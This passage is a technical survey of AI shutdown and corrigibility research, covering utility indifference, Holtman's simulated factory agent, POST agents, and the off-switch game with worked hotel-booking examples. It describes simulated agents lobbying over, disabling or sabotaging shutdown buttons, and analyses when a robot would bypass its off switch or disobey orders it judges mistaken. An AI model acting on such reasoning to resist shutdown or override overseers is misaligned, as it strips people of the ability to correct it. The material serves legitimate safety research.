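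Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed using the real probability of the button being pressed instead of a fixed weight. Their agent looks for an action that is best when this probability is fixed at some value, and that also produces the same value in reality. Such an action may not exist under ordinary conditioning. In Arbital's asteroid case, the AI keeps changing its mind because each plan changes the probability it was based on. Olah and Taylor's full proposal therefore uses interventions. Arbital reports a suspicion that their agent would assign the actual world a very low or zero probability, because the calculation cuts the real connections between the button and everything else.

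An agent that bases its choices on imagined worlds where the button is unpressed is also easy to exploit. Suppose somebody who knows the button will be pressed asks the agent to give up 1 unit of utility now in return for 2 later if the button stays unpressed. The agent accepts because it gains 1 in the imagined world, but it always loses 1 in the real world. The causal repair stops the agent from arranging its own shutdown after bad luck, but the agent still makes bad bets about the button.

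### Events the agent cannot influence

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, studied the same problem using the example of a robot that works at a concert venue. The robot first decides who gets an "18 and over" wristband, and later sells drinks to people wearing one. Half the visitors are old enough, and two-thirds look like they belong to their actual age group. The robot loses 1 if it asks for ID. A human checks its wristband decisions one time in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 if the check finds a wrong decision. It gains 1 for serving a drink to somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for serving somebody without one.

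The wristbands were supposed to control the robot's later behaviour, but the robot decides who gets them. It expects a utility of about 0.5 per visitor if it gives wristbands only to visitors who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives one to everybody.

One solution is to make the drinks reward depend on whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had followed a default policy of always checking ID. The robot can't change what would have happened under that policy, so it has no reason to hand out false wristbands. But the actual wristband no longer determines the reward. With a shutdown button, the agent would respond to the press that would have happened under the default policy, and might ignore the press that did happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that this method is not useful if humans want the actual event to give them control.

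For that purpose they use substitute events whose probability the agent cannot influence. The concert robot's reward for drinks counts only if a human checked the visitor, and it depends on whether the visitor had valid ID. The robot can't affect who gets checked and can never rule out that a check took place, so it does best by serving the visitors it believes are adults. This keeps control in the actual world, but designers have to find suitable substitute events for each application.

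A third method is the closest to the 2015 design. When the agent switches from one reward function to another, it receives a correction equal to the most it could still have expected under the old function minus what it expects under the new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke calculate both values from the agent's actual history, so the correction does not make up for a coin toss the agent has already lost. The agent maximises the old reward before the switch and the new reward after it. But it has no reason to keep the correction, because deleting it would not change its expected reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, which would make the correction more stable by giving the agent a small stake in what happens after the switch.

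Some learning systems are indifferent to interruption without any correction. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau studied reinforcement learners, which learn from rewards by trial and error. As Arbital explains, a standard Q-learning agent values each state by the best state it could reach next, so an interruption does not teach it that the preceding state was bad. A standard SARSA agent learns from the rewards it actually receives, so it may learn to avoid interruptions, although a simple change to the algorithm prevents this. Armstrong and Orseau assumed that agents could not modify themselves, so their result covers the incentive to resist interruption but not whether an agent would keep its shutdown function when rewriting its own code.

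### Holtman's corrected factory agent

Holtman's correction also uses the state of the world when the button is pressed. It equals the value of continuing with the normal reward minus the value of switching to the shutdown reward. The 2015 formula uses the agent's expectations from before the press, which lets the agent profit from bad luck. In Holtman's basic factory simulation, the corrected agent did not lobby over the button, even when one action could move the press by five time steps. It also refused the coin gamble when the chance of winning was 30% or 40%.

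The agent still took the gamble at 60%, including the arm that pressed the button after a loss. The gamble was worth taking on its own, and the arm did not make it worse. Holtman counts this as a failure of the ban on causing a press. The agent was also willing to disable the button if doing so raised production by 1% for one step. The correction makes the agent indifferent to the switch of rewards, but does not remove its other reasons to interfere with the button.

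Holtman proposes making interference with the button difficult. The agent's core could require a steady stream of signed permission messages from a control centre and treat their absence as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre. This may be good engineering, but it relies on the agent concluding that interference is not worthwhile, which is the kind of barrier Soares and colleagues wanted to avoid.

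The corrected agent also ignored a button press it knew was coming. In one run, it stopped production just before the press to build an improved assembly line, which it never used. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 to the normal reward whenever the agent's expected shutdown reward fell below a set minimum. The agent then gave up one car to protect equipment it would need after the press. When assembly lines with and without a stop function cost the same, it built the one with the stop function.

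This addresses the conflict between successors and normal work by redefining normal work. Holtman proves that his agent maximises its normal reward before a press, but that reward includes the penalty. He also tried reducing the correction to 90% of its full size. The agent then gave enough weight to the period after the press to avoid building the unstoppable line, but it also started lobbying again.

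The penalty depends on what the shutdown reward measures. In the factory, that reward counts finished petrol cars. A helper that makes only petrol engines does not reduce the reward, so none of Holtman's agents has a reason to give such a helper a stop function. Holtman expects capable agents to want helpers they can redirect when plans change, and assumes that this will be enough to satisfy the requirement about successors. His claim to meet all five desiderata depends on that assumption. The assumption is plausible for helpers the agent may want to redirect, but a helper under the agent's control will not necessarily obey the programmers' button.

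Holtman also argues that the 2015 model made indifference look worse than it is, because it placed the utility function outside the world, where nothing could alter it. His model stores the reward function inside the world, and his agent has a reason to protect it, but only up to a point. When an imagined cat offered the agent extra petrol cars to remove the correction term, the agent refused 4 cars and accepted 6. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it refused 5,004 and accepted 5,006. A higher penalty would make the agent refuse larger bribes, but might also make it devote a lot of resources to protection against giant meteorites.

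Holtman found that the minus sign also gave his agent an incentive to build a device that would sabotage any agent whose core contained only the shutdown reward. The device would never operate in reality, but it would lower the value that the correction subtracts and so raise the agent's utility. In simulation, the agent built the device and started lobbying for an earlier button press. Holtman fixed this by giving the agent in the imagined calculation the same stored reward function as the real one, so the device would not sabotage it.

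### Agents that do not compare long and short lives

In Thornley's design, which he developed further in 2025, the agent has no preference between long and short lives, but the design doesn't try to make them equally good. Thorstad states the condition as Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, where a trajectory is a complete history of the agent's actions and the states that follow. The agent may prefer one trajectory to another only if they have the same length.

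If either life gets slightly better, an indifferent agent starts to prefer it, but a POST agent still has no preference. The POST agent's designers therefore don't have to keep two values in balance or add a correction term that could compensate the agent for a disaster.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in gridworlds, small simulated grids where an agent moves one square at a time and collects coins. The agent can make its run longer by moving onto a button. Thorstad describes their two measures, neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent produces every possible run length equally often. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could collect in a run of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

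Thorstad objects that an agent can score perfectly on this measure of usefulness and still achieve far less than it could. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and ten in a long one. If it chooses the length at random and collects every coin available, it scores perfectly on both measures but averages 5.5 coins. An agent that always extends its run gets ten. If the long run offered a thousand coins, the neutral agent would still choose the short one half the time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The objection matters most when staying in operation is part of the job, as with a robot that must recharge itself. If people alone decide when the agent stops, it loses nothing by being neutral, since it still does as well as it can in the time it has.

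POST also doesn't solve the problem of the helper. The robot can compare two painting jobs of the same length, and it prefers the one worth 10 with an unstoppable helper to the one worth 9.9 with a stoppable helper. Counting the helper's running time as part of the trajectory wouldn't fix this, because the robot would have no preference for the shorter trajectory that a stop function makes possible, and so no reason to spend time adding one.

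## The off-switch game

Utility indifference and Thornley's design are both meant to leave an agent with no preference about whether it is shut down. The game approach is instead meant to produce a robot that prefers to let a human decide.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first formal version of an assistance game. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what people want from how they behave. A robot that simply adopted what it found would watch people in the morning and learn to want coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead give the robot one fixed goal, to maximise the human's reward, and leave it to find out what that reward is. A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, or CIRL game, has these parts:

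- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ and a fixed parameter θ that describes what the human wants
- a prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less

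Only the human learns θ at the start. At each step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. The best solution is the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward.

In the paper's example, a person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. Suppose the person makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. A robot that sees two staples concludes that θ is below 1/3 and makes 90 staples, with an expected value of 75. Without seeing the person's choice, its best option would be to make 50 of each, worth 50. Averaged over the person's possible choices, watching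 first raises the expected value of the robot's work from 50 to about 67.

The person also has a reason to teach the robot. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better by making one of each, which gives up 0.02 but sends the robot a more useful signal. Teaching and learning both follow from the shared reward and the robot's ignorance of θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not program them into either player.

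These solutions assume that the two players can coordinate perfectly in advance, which the paper acknowledges is infeasible with real people. Hadfield-Menell said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he takes a broad view of what counts as an assistance game, and gave the off-switch game as an example.

### Three moves and a reply

The off-switch game has a single round. The robot is considering one action, a, whose value to the human is U_a. The human knows U_a but cannot write down her utility function correctly, so the robot has only a belief about it, in the form of a probability distribution. The robot moves first and has three choices:

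- *Act* (a): bypass human oversight, by disabling the off switch or in some other way, and carry out the action.
- *Wait* (w(a)): tell the human what it would like to do, and let her decide.
- *Switch off* (s): shut itself down.

If the robot waits, the human either switches it off or lets it go ahead. Both players receive the same payoff:

| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it go ahead |
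|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U_a |
| Act | U_a | U_a |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

Setting the value of being off to 0 only fixes the scale. U_a is positive if the action is better for the human than having the robot off, and negative if it is worse. The human's choice affects the payoff only if the robot waits.

Write π(U_a) for the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when its value is U_a. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the robot's incentive to defer by

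Δ = E[π(U_a) × U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}.

The first term is the expected value of waiting. The second is the value of the better alternative, which is acting if the robot expects the action to help and switching itself off if it expects harm. The robot waits when Δ is positive and takes that alternative when Δ is negative.

Nalisnick's University of Amsterdam lecture slides, *The Off-Switch Problem*, use a simpler Δ that compares waiting only with acting. This gives the same answer when E[U_a] is positive but exaggerates the incentive to wait when E[U_a] is negative, because a robot that expects to do harm by acting could also avoid that harm by switching itself off.

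### Theorem 1

In this game, a rational human lets the action go ahead if U_a is zero or more and switches the robot off if U_a is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the robot faces such a human, Δ is never negative, so waiting is always at least as good as the alternatives. They also prove that Δ is greater than zero if the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U_a, so waiting is then strictly better.

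If the action is good, waiting lets the human allow it, and the payoff is U_a. If it is bad, she stops it, and the payoff is 0. Waiting therefore yields max{U_a, 0}, the larger of the two. Acting yields U_a and switching off yields 0, and neither can exceed max{U_a, 0}. Since waiting is at least as good as either alternative for every value of U_a, it is at least as good on average, so Δ cannot be negative.

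To find the size of Δ, split the robot's expectations into two parts:

G = E[U_a | U_a > 0] × Pr(U_a > 0)

L = E[−U_a | U_a < 0] × Pr(U_a < 0)

G is the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good, and L is the expected harm from the cases where it is bad. Acting is worth G − L, because the robot gets the good cases and the bad ones. Waiting is worth G, because the human stops the bad ones. Switching off is worth 0. This gives

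Δ = G − max{G − L, 0} = min{L, G}.

If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, both G and L are positive, and so is the smaller of them.

The robot's gain from waiting, Δ, depends on what it would otherwise have done. If it would have acted, Δ equals L, the harm the human prevents. If it would have switched itself off, Δ equals G, the benefit of the good actions the human allows. The robot therefore has no incentive to shut itself down early either.

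The theorem holds for any belief that gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U_a. If the robot is certain that the action will do no harm, L is zero and so is Δ. The robot is then indifferent between waiting and acting, and even a slight chance that the human will wrongly refuse makes it act.

### Booking a hotel

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an example from Russell's 2019 book. A robot assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60.

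The average of that range is 10, so booking without asking is worth 10. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks, it expects Alice to approve with probability 0.6, because 60 of the 100 units in the range are above zero. The bookings she approves are worth between 0 and 60, or 30 on average. The bookings she refuses are worth 0 because they do not happen.

| Assistant's move | Expected utility |
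|---|---|
| Book without asking | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Ask Alice | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 |

Δ is therefore 18 − 10 = 8. The formula min{L, G} gives the same answer. Alice would dislike the hotel with probability 0.4, and a booking she dislikes leaves her worse off by 20 on average, so L is 8, while G is 18. The assistant gains 8 by asking because it avoids the bookings that Alice would have regretted.

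Even when the assistant is fairly sure of the answer, it slightly prefers to ask. In a second example from Neth, it thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, which makes it 90% sure that Alice will want the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Δ is only 0.5. The worst possible outcome is a quarter as bad as before, but Δ is a sixteenth as large, because a bad booking is both less likely and less harmful.

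Reversing the first range makes the booking worth between −60 and 40. The assistant now expects a loss of 10 from booking, so it would do nothing if it could not ask. Alice would approve with probability 0.4, and the bookings she approved would be worth 20 on average, so asking is worth 8 and Δ is again 8. This time asking lets the assistant make a good booking that it would otherwise have missed.

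Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when the robot's belief follows a normal distribution. Δ rises as the belief becomes more spread out and falls quickly as its mean moves away from zero. With a rational human and a standard deviation of 10, Δ is about 4 when the mean is 0, about 0.8 when the mean is 10, and less than 0.1 when the mean is 20.

A positive Δ may therefore be too small to matter in practice. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out that the original game has no penalty for seeking human feedback, since an approved action yields as much utility as one the robot takes on its own. They cite a result by Freedman and Gleave that the game's main conclusions depend on this. If the time lost to each question reduced Alice's utility by 1, the assistant would still ask in the first example, where Δ was 8, but would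 book without asking in the second.

### Deference as a way of learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the argument for Theorem 1 as exactly analogous to a theorem about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good proved a well-known version in 1967. It concerns someone who must choose an action and can first learn, at no cost, which of several possibilities is true. If p(E) is the probability of learning E, then

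Σ p(E) × max E[utility of action | E] ≥ max E[utility of action],

where each maximum is over the available actions and the sum is over everything the person might learn. The left side is the value of learning and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. After learning E, the person can always stick with the action they would have chosen anyway, so on average the information cannot make them worse off. It makes them better off if some possible E would change their choice.

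In the hotel example, the assistant can learn either that Alice approves or that she refuses. If she approves, the expected value of the booking rises from 10 to 30, and the assistant would book. If she refuses, it falls to −20, and the assistant would do nothing. Learning her answer before choosing is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, the same as deferring.

The two are equal because Alice always makes the choice that the assistant would make after hearing her answer. But a robot that values information does not necessarily want to hand over the decision. As Neth points out, if the human's signal may be misleading, a robot could want to hear the human's opinion but keep the power to overrule it.

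Good's theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that it is certain it will update by Bayes' rule, and that learning does not change its options or its utility function. Neth doubts that AI systems will meet these conditions. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and agents that follow them sometimes avoid information because it might mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, and an agent that gives any probability to updating wrongly will sometimes expect to do better by turning down free information.

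These doubts matter little in the one-round game with a rational human. Asking Alice is at least as good as booking or doing nothing, whatever the hotel is worth to her, so even an agent that cared only about the worst case would have no reason to avoid asking. The assistant doesn't need to update correctly either, because Alice decides and the assistant only has to carry out her decision. The doubts become serious when her answer could be wrong, or when the assistant can reconsider after hearing it.

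Neth also mentions that a proposal might change what Alice wants. The game excludes this by fixing U_a before the robot moves. If the robot could change U_a, it might have an incentive to give Alice preferences that were easier to satisfy. Letting her switch the robot off would not solve that problem, since by then she might approve of what it was doing.

### A person or a bolt of lightning

Suppose Alice's answer comes from a faulty device that approves 60% of bookings at random. The assistant hears "yes" as often as before, but the answer no longer depends on what the hotel is worth to her. Asking is now worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, while booking without asking is still worth 10. Δ has fallen from 8 to −4, so the assistant books without asking.

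Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point in general terms. If the human is a random part of the environment and lets the action go ahead with a fixed probability p, then waiting is worth p × E[U_a]. This lies between 0 and E[U_a], so it can never beat the better of switching off and acting. The robot is at most indifferent, for example when p is 1 or when E[U_a] is zero. It has a positive incentive to wait only because the human's decision is connected to the value of the action.

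"The Off-Switch Game" compares its result with the indifference results of Soares and colleagues, whose design had to adjust the utility function to offset what the agent would lose by being shut down. The robot in the off-switch game needs no such adjustment, because a rational human's decision to press the switch is itself evidence against continuing.

A robot of this kind treats different causes of shutdown differently. It has reason to shelter from lightning, which strikes whether the robot's plans are good or bad, but also to leave its switch within a sensible person's reach. The correction term in the 2015 design, by contrast, applies to every press, whatever caused it.

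In the off-switch game, the robot defers because the human's decisions are informative. The drawback is that it will stop deferring if it concludes that they are not. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) say in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that deference depends essentially on how confident the agent is that it would make the right decision and how confident it is that the human would. The 2015 requirement to shut down when told does not depend on the agent's opinion of the person pressing the button.

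### Uncertainty without learning

Uncertainty about the goal is not enough to make a robot defer. Suppose one assistant is certain the hotel is worth 10 to Alice, while another thinks it could be worth anything from −40 to 60. Both book the hotel if they can't ask her. When asking is possible, the uncertain assistant gains 8 by doing so and the certain one gains nothing.

This is an instance of a well-known result about Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step and collects rewards. If the agent is unsure which reward function is correct and cannot find out more, it behaves as if its reward function were the probability-weighted average of the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that an off switch violates the assumption that the agent can't find out more, provided the agent treats being switched off as evidence about its reward.

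The office-supplies example works the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the human has finished demonstrating and the robot works alone, its best policy is to maximise reward for the average θ in its belief. A robot that has seen two staples acts as though θ were 1/6, even though θ could be anything from 0 to 1/3. Its remaining uncertainty about what the human wants has no effect on what it does.

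In conference slides, Russell (2017) called uncertainty about the reward "irrelevant in standard decision problems" unless the agent can learn more. He added that AI researchers had largely ignored this kind of uncertainty, although other kinds had been central to the field since the early 1980s.

Designers therefore cannot make a robot defer just by giving it a long list of possible goals. In the 2015 model, an agent given a hundred candidate functions in place of U_N would maximize their weighted average, which would act as a new U_N and create the same incentives to resist shutdown. To defer, the agent must also expect the human's decision to reveal something about which candidate is right.

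### How uncertain to make the robot

Since Δ grows with uncertainty, a designer might want to make a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this with a model in which a designer programs a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows how preferences vary among customers, for example from market research. The robot will receive a noisy signal of what its own customer wants. The designer can keep the robot uncertain by programming it to believe the signal is noisier than it is.

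They assumed normal distributions for the customers' preferences and for the noise, and calculated how much value the robot would produce at each level of uncertainty. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what correct Bayesian updating would give it. Above that level, Δ kept rising, but the robot produced less value. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

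Extra uncertainty can lead to worse results when a robot has several options, because the robot has to use what it knows to decide which one to propose. If there is only one possible action, the human is rational and asking has no downside, a robot that always waits for the human's decision gets the best possible result.

In an example with invented numbers, each customer likes exactly one hotel in town, which is worth 30 to them, and dislikes the others, which are worth −10 each. An assistant can propose only one hotel. Alice, a customer, sends it a message naming the hotel she likes, and the message arrives correctly 80% of the time. One assistant knows how reliable the message is. Another believes the message is pure noise, so it proposes a hotel at random.

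| Assistant | Expected value of asking | Expected value of booking without asking | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the message is 80% reliable | 24 | 22 | 2 |
| Ignores the message, two hotels in town | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Ignores the message, ten hotels in town | 3 | −6 | 3 |

The assistants that ignore the message have a stronger incentive to defer and are less useful to Alice. The loss is 9 with two hotels and 21 with ten, because a random choice is less likely to be right when there are more hotels. Alice can veto a bad proposal, but the assistant does not learn from her veto in time which hotel she wanted. An assistant that only underestimated the message's reliability would still propose the hotel named in the message, so in this simple example the whole loss comes from ignoring it. In the model with normal distributions, milder errors also cause a loss.

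Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They also expect that as robots' decisions become more complex, it will become harder to give them an incentive to accept oversight. Nalisnick adds that a robot whose prior always leaves room for harm will always stop and ask, so nothing is automated. The payoff table leaves out this drawback because it assigns no penalty to waiting. An assistant that asked Alice about every purchase would be perfectly deferential but would save her little work.

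If the human is rational and asking them has no downside, a robot with the correct amount of uncertainty has no reason to disable its off switch. Designers would need to make the robot more uncertain than that only if they wanted a safety margin, for instance because asking has a downside or people sometimes answer wrongly. The analysis shows that this extra uncertainty makes the robot less useful.

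### What the one-round game leaves out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list several complications for future work. The robot might face a penalty for disabling its switch, or have more moves. The human might be unsure what the robot is planning, or there might be a second human. They also want to study games with many rounds and the effects of misspecification, since Theorem 1 concerns the robot's own belief about U_a, which could be wrong.

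A penalty for disabling the switch would only strengthen deference. It is a bigger problem if the human is unsure of the robot's plans, because the proof assumes she knows the action's exact value, U_a. That value depends on facts as well as tastes. Alice may know precisely what she likes in a hotel and still approve a bad one because she hasn't heard about the building work next door. Garber and colleagues call this a major limitation, since people worry most about shutdown with very capable systems, which might know a great deal that humans do not.

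The game also assumes that a robot that waits for the human's decision will follow it. Nalisnick notes that it may be hard to ensure that an agent carries out the action it showed the human. If an assistant proposed a cheap hotel to Alice and then booked an expensive one, asking her permission would have given her no control.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their model leaves out an important possibility, that the assistant has a second source of information about the objective. In the hotel example, such a source would remove the incentive to defer. Suppose the assistant could search Alice's old messages and find out for certain whether she would like the hotel. It could then book the hotel only if she would like it, which is worth 18, the same as asking her. Δ is therefore zero relative to this alternative. If asking Alice took any time, the assistant would do better to rely on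 the messages instead.

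## When the human errs or knows less

The hotel assistant defers to Alice because she knows what the booking is worth to her and always answers correctly. But real people misread questions, press the wrong button and often know less than the machine they supervise. If the assistant allows for this, and all its beliefs are correct, including its estimate of how often Alice is wrong, it will sometimes have good reason not to ask her.

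### A noisy human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car already knows what it should do and a toddler could not tell whether something was wrong with the driving. They prove that when the robot is certain what the action is worth, waiting for the human's decision is optimal only if the human is rational.

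In their model of human error, the human lets the action go ahead with probability

π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a / β)).

The number β measures how noisy Alice's decisions are. As β approaches zero she becomes rational, and as it grows her decisions get closer to coin tosses. She errs mostly when little is at stake. If β is 10, she wrongly refuses a hotel worth 5 to her 38% of the time, but refuses one worth 30 only 5% of the time.

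Theorem 2 gives the robot's incentive to defer when its belief about U_a follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

C stands for a correction, in which the human overrides what the robot would have done by itself. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so a correction is a press of the off switch. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so a correction is permission to go ahead. The term |μ| Pr(C) is the expected loss from corrections if they came at random, since each one would then lose |μ| on average.

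The other term is the benefit of corrections that are not random. The slope of π, written π′, is how much more likely the human is to allow the action when its value rises slightly. E[π′] is the average of that slope over the robot's belief, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as a loose measure of how rational the human is. The formula multiplies it by σ² because the human's good judgement helps the robot more when the robot is less certain of the action's value.

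The proof uses the fact that, when U_a is normally distributed, E[U_a π] = μ E[π] + σ² E[π′]. When μ is positive, Δ is the value of waiting, E[U_a π], minus the value of acting, μ. Substituting gives Δ = σ² E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that the human presses the switch.

If E[π′] is negative, the human is on average more likely to allow worse actions, and the robot never defers to her. For the noisy human, E[π′] equals E[π(1 − π)] / β. The incentive to defer therefore shrinks when β is large. It also shrinks when the human's decision is almost fully predictable, because π(1 − π) is then close to zero.

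The next table uses invented numbers, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10.

| β | σ² E[π′] | Cost if corrections were random | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rational) | 2.42 | 1.59 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 3.03 | −1.25 |

With more noise, the human overrides the robot more often and the robot learns less from her decisions. The break-even point in this model is β = σ² / (2|μ|). The robot tolerates no noise if it has no uncertainty, and any amount if its mean is exactly zero, because it then has no opinion for the human to override.

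### Whether a refusal would change the robot's mind

Rearranging the definition of Δ gives a test that works for any belief and any pattern of errors. If the robot would otherwise act, then waiting makes a difference only when the human refuses, so

Δ = −Pr(refusal) × E[U_a | refusal].

A robot that would otherwise act lets the human stop it exactly when her refusal would lead it to expect the action to do harm. A robot that would otherwise switch itself off defers to her when her approval would persuade it to act.

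The hotel example shows how much error this allows. The arithmetic is not from any of the papers. The booking is worth between −40 and 60, and Alice now gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the hotel is worth to her. Asking is worth 18 if she answers correctly. If she answers wrongly, she approves only the hotels she will dislike, which is worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Asking is therefore worth

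18(1 − ε) − 8ε = 18 − 26ε.

Booking without asking is worth 10, so the assistant stops asking once Alice's error rate ε passes 8/26, or about 0.31. If she errs 20% of the time, a refusal lowers the expected value of the booking from 10 to about −6, so the assistant has reason to let her decide. If she errs 40% of the time, the expected value after a refusal is still 5, so the assistant would book anyway and doesn't give her the choice.

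A more confident assistant tolerates much less error. Neth finds that when the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, the assistant books without asking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. The highest error rate the assistant tolerates is min{G, L} / (G + L), where G is the expected benefit and L is the expected harm. This rate never exceeds one half, and it falls towards zero as the assistant becomes surer of its plan.

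In these examples, the robot always has less reason to ask as the human makes more errors. But *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) reports cases with two interacting robots where a robot becomes more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational.

### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

Wängberg and colleagues objected that normal distributions and Hadfield-Menell's error curve are often unnatural assumptions. Because standard game theory assumes rational players, Wängberg and colleagues represented an irrational human as a rational one with a random utility function. Someone who chooses correctly with probability p behaves like someone who maximises her true utility with probability p and its opposite the rest of the time.

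They then reduced the robot's choice to five numbers:

- p, the probability that the action is good
- g, its average value if it is good
- b, its average value if it is bad, which is negative
- r⁺, the probability that the human decides correctly when the action is good
- r⁻, the probability that she decides correctly when it is bad

Switching off is worth 0 and acting is worth pg + (1 − p)b. Waiting is worth p r⁺ g + (1 − p)(1 − r⁻)b, because the action goes ahead when the human rightly approves a good one or wrongly approves a bad one. (The theorem as printed has r⁻ where 1 − r⁻ belongs, but the proof has the correct term.)

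Separating the two kinds of error shows which one leads the robot to avoid its off switch. With the hotel numbers, asking is better than booking by

8r⁻ − 18(1 − r⁺).

The first part is the gain from Alice's correct refusals, and the second is the loss from her wrong ones. If she approves everything, both parts are zero and the assistant loses nothing by asking. If she refuses every bad hotel but also half of the good ones, the total is 8 − 9 = −1, and the assistant books without asking. A robot that expects its plan to help would therefore rather submit to someone who approves everything than to someone careful who refuses too often. This is awkward for a safety mechanism, since people are likely to press an off switch when they only suspect a problem, and will often be wrong.

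Wängberg and colleagues say their result covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, but the five numbers are not always enough. The formula multiplies the average value of a good action by the average chance that the human approves it, which is correct only if her accuracy doesn't depend on how good the action is. Suppose good hotels are worth 2 or 58 with equal probability, and Alice wrongly refuses half of those worth 2 but none of those worth 58. The formula gives asking about a good hotel a value of 0.75 × 30 = 22.5, but the true value is 29.5. The formula undervalues deferring when people make most of their mistakes over small stakes, as in Hadfield-Menell's model.

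### Obeying a stream of orders

A robot that works for someone over a long time can learn from her past decisions as well as her present one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which the human orders an action in every round and the robot chooses whether to carry it out. The human's reward depends on features of the action, such as the price or noise level of a hotel the robot books, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Only the human knows the weights. She usually orders the best action but sometimes makes a mistake.

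"Should Robots be Obedient?" defines *obedience* as the probability that the robot follows the human's order, and the *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward the robot expects to earn compared with following the order. A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0, so a robot can only gain an advantage by sometimes disobeying.

A robot can serve Alice better by combining what it learns from many of her orders than by obeying each one. If she has chosen a quiet hotel on 95 trips out of 100, an order for a room above a nightclub is probably a slip. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot acts on the average of the weights it still considers possible, given all the orders so far, and never does worse in expectation than a blindly obedient one.

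They also prove that this robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is rational. If she never makes mistakes, every set of weights consistent with her orders makes the latest order the best action, so the average of those weights does too. If she does make mistakes, the robot eventually learns the true weights. It then earns the largest possible advantage and follows her orders only when they are the best ones.

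In the simulations, the robot chose among 10 actions with 10 features each, the weights and features came from standard normal distributions, and β was 2. The robot used maximum likelihood, picking the weights that made the past orders most probable. Its advantage rose towards the maximum while its obedience fell to the rate at which the human's orders were optimal. With a noisier human, the robot could eventually gain more, but it took longer to learn from her.

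The method of learning affects how soon a robot starts to disobey. A maximum-likelihood robot with suitable limits on its weights follows the first order if some set of weights would make the ordered action best. Milli and colleagues prove that no other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights is more obedient to that order. A robot with a strong prior may overrule even the first order. But no robot that acts on such an estimate follows an order for an action that no weights would make best. In the paper's example, one action scores −1 on both features, another scores 0 on both, and a third scores 1 on both. No weights make the middle action better than both of the others, so the robot will not carry it out, even if the human wants it.

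Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience because their models of people are likely to be wrong. They note that a robot can obey blindly for a fixed number of rounds and still reach the maximum advantage later. This makes the early period safer but gives no lasting guarantee, because if "shut down" is one of the orders, an experienced robot obeys it only when it agrees. The weights in the model also never change, so if Alice started to like nightclubs, the robot would at first treat her new orders as slips.

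### A rational human who knows less

People who reason well can also give wrong answers because they lack information. Garber and colleagues study this in the partially observable off-switch game, which keeps the three moves and shared payoff of the original game. The human is rational, but she and the assistant each see only part of the situation. Garber and colleagues note that there is still no penalty for asking her.

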